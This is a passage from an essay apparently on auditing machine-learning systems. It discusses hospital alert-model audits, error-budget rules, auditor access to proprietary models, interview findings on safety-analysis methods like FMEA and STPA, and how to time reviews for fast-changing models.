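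Kroll and colleagues describe a practice at large internet companies that offers a partial remedy. Managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, and if it exceeds that limit, engineers can delay new features until the service is reliable again. A hospital could similarly decide, before anyone sees the results, to change the alert threshold or suspend the alerts if the detection rate falls below a certain figure. Managers can still override the rule, but they have to do so openly. The hospital's board can also check a year later how many of the audit's findings led to a tested change. If none do for several years, the board should stop paying for the audit or change the auditor.

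Secrecy makes some audit questions harder to answer than others. Wong and colleagues found the differences in thresholds, the false alerts and the missing scores by comparing a proprietary model's scores with what happened to patients. A hospital can do the same without seeing the model's code, but it cannot so easily find out why the model misses certain patients or whether the next version will miss different ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do. The audit report should at least list what the auditor asked for and did not get.

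As for speed, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people whose work at six companies included the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They explained FMEA and STPA and asked for first impressions. Many interviewees liked the structure these methods would give their work, but one product manager said they were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". The researchers did not measure how long an analysis took, so the interviews are evidence of expected difficulties, not of actual delays.

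The difficulties they described were mostly about incentives. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, and the people who assessed a risk often could not make anyone reduce it. They also expected trouble deciding where a system's boundary lay, and a faster method would not help with any of these problems.

Speed is still a problem for a company that changes its models every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the timing of each check to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors could examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated tools to monitor the system's behaviour continuously. A team would then draw the control structure once and revise only the parts that a release affects. This approach would work only if the reviews were compulsory. Some of the people Rismani and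 colleagues interviewed worked in companies where ethical reviews were optional for teams, and the teams in the greatest hurry have the most reason to decline them.
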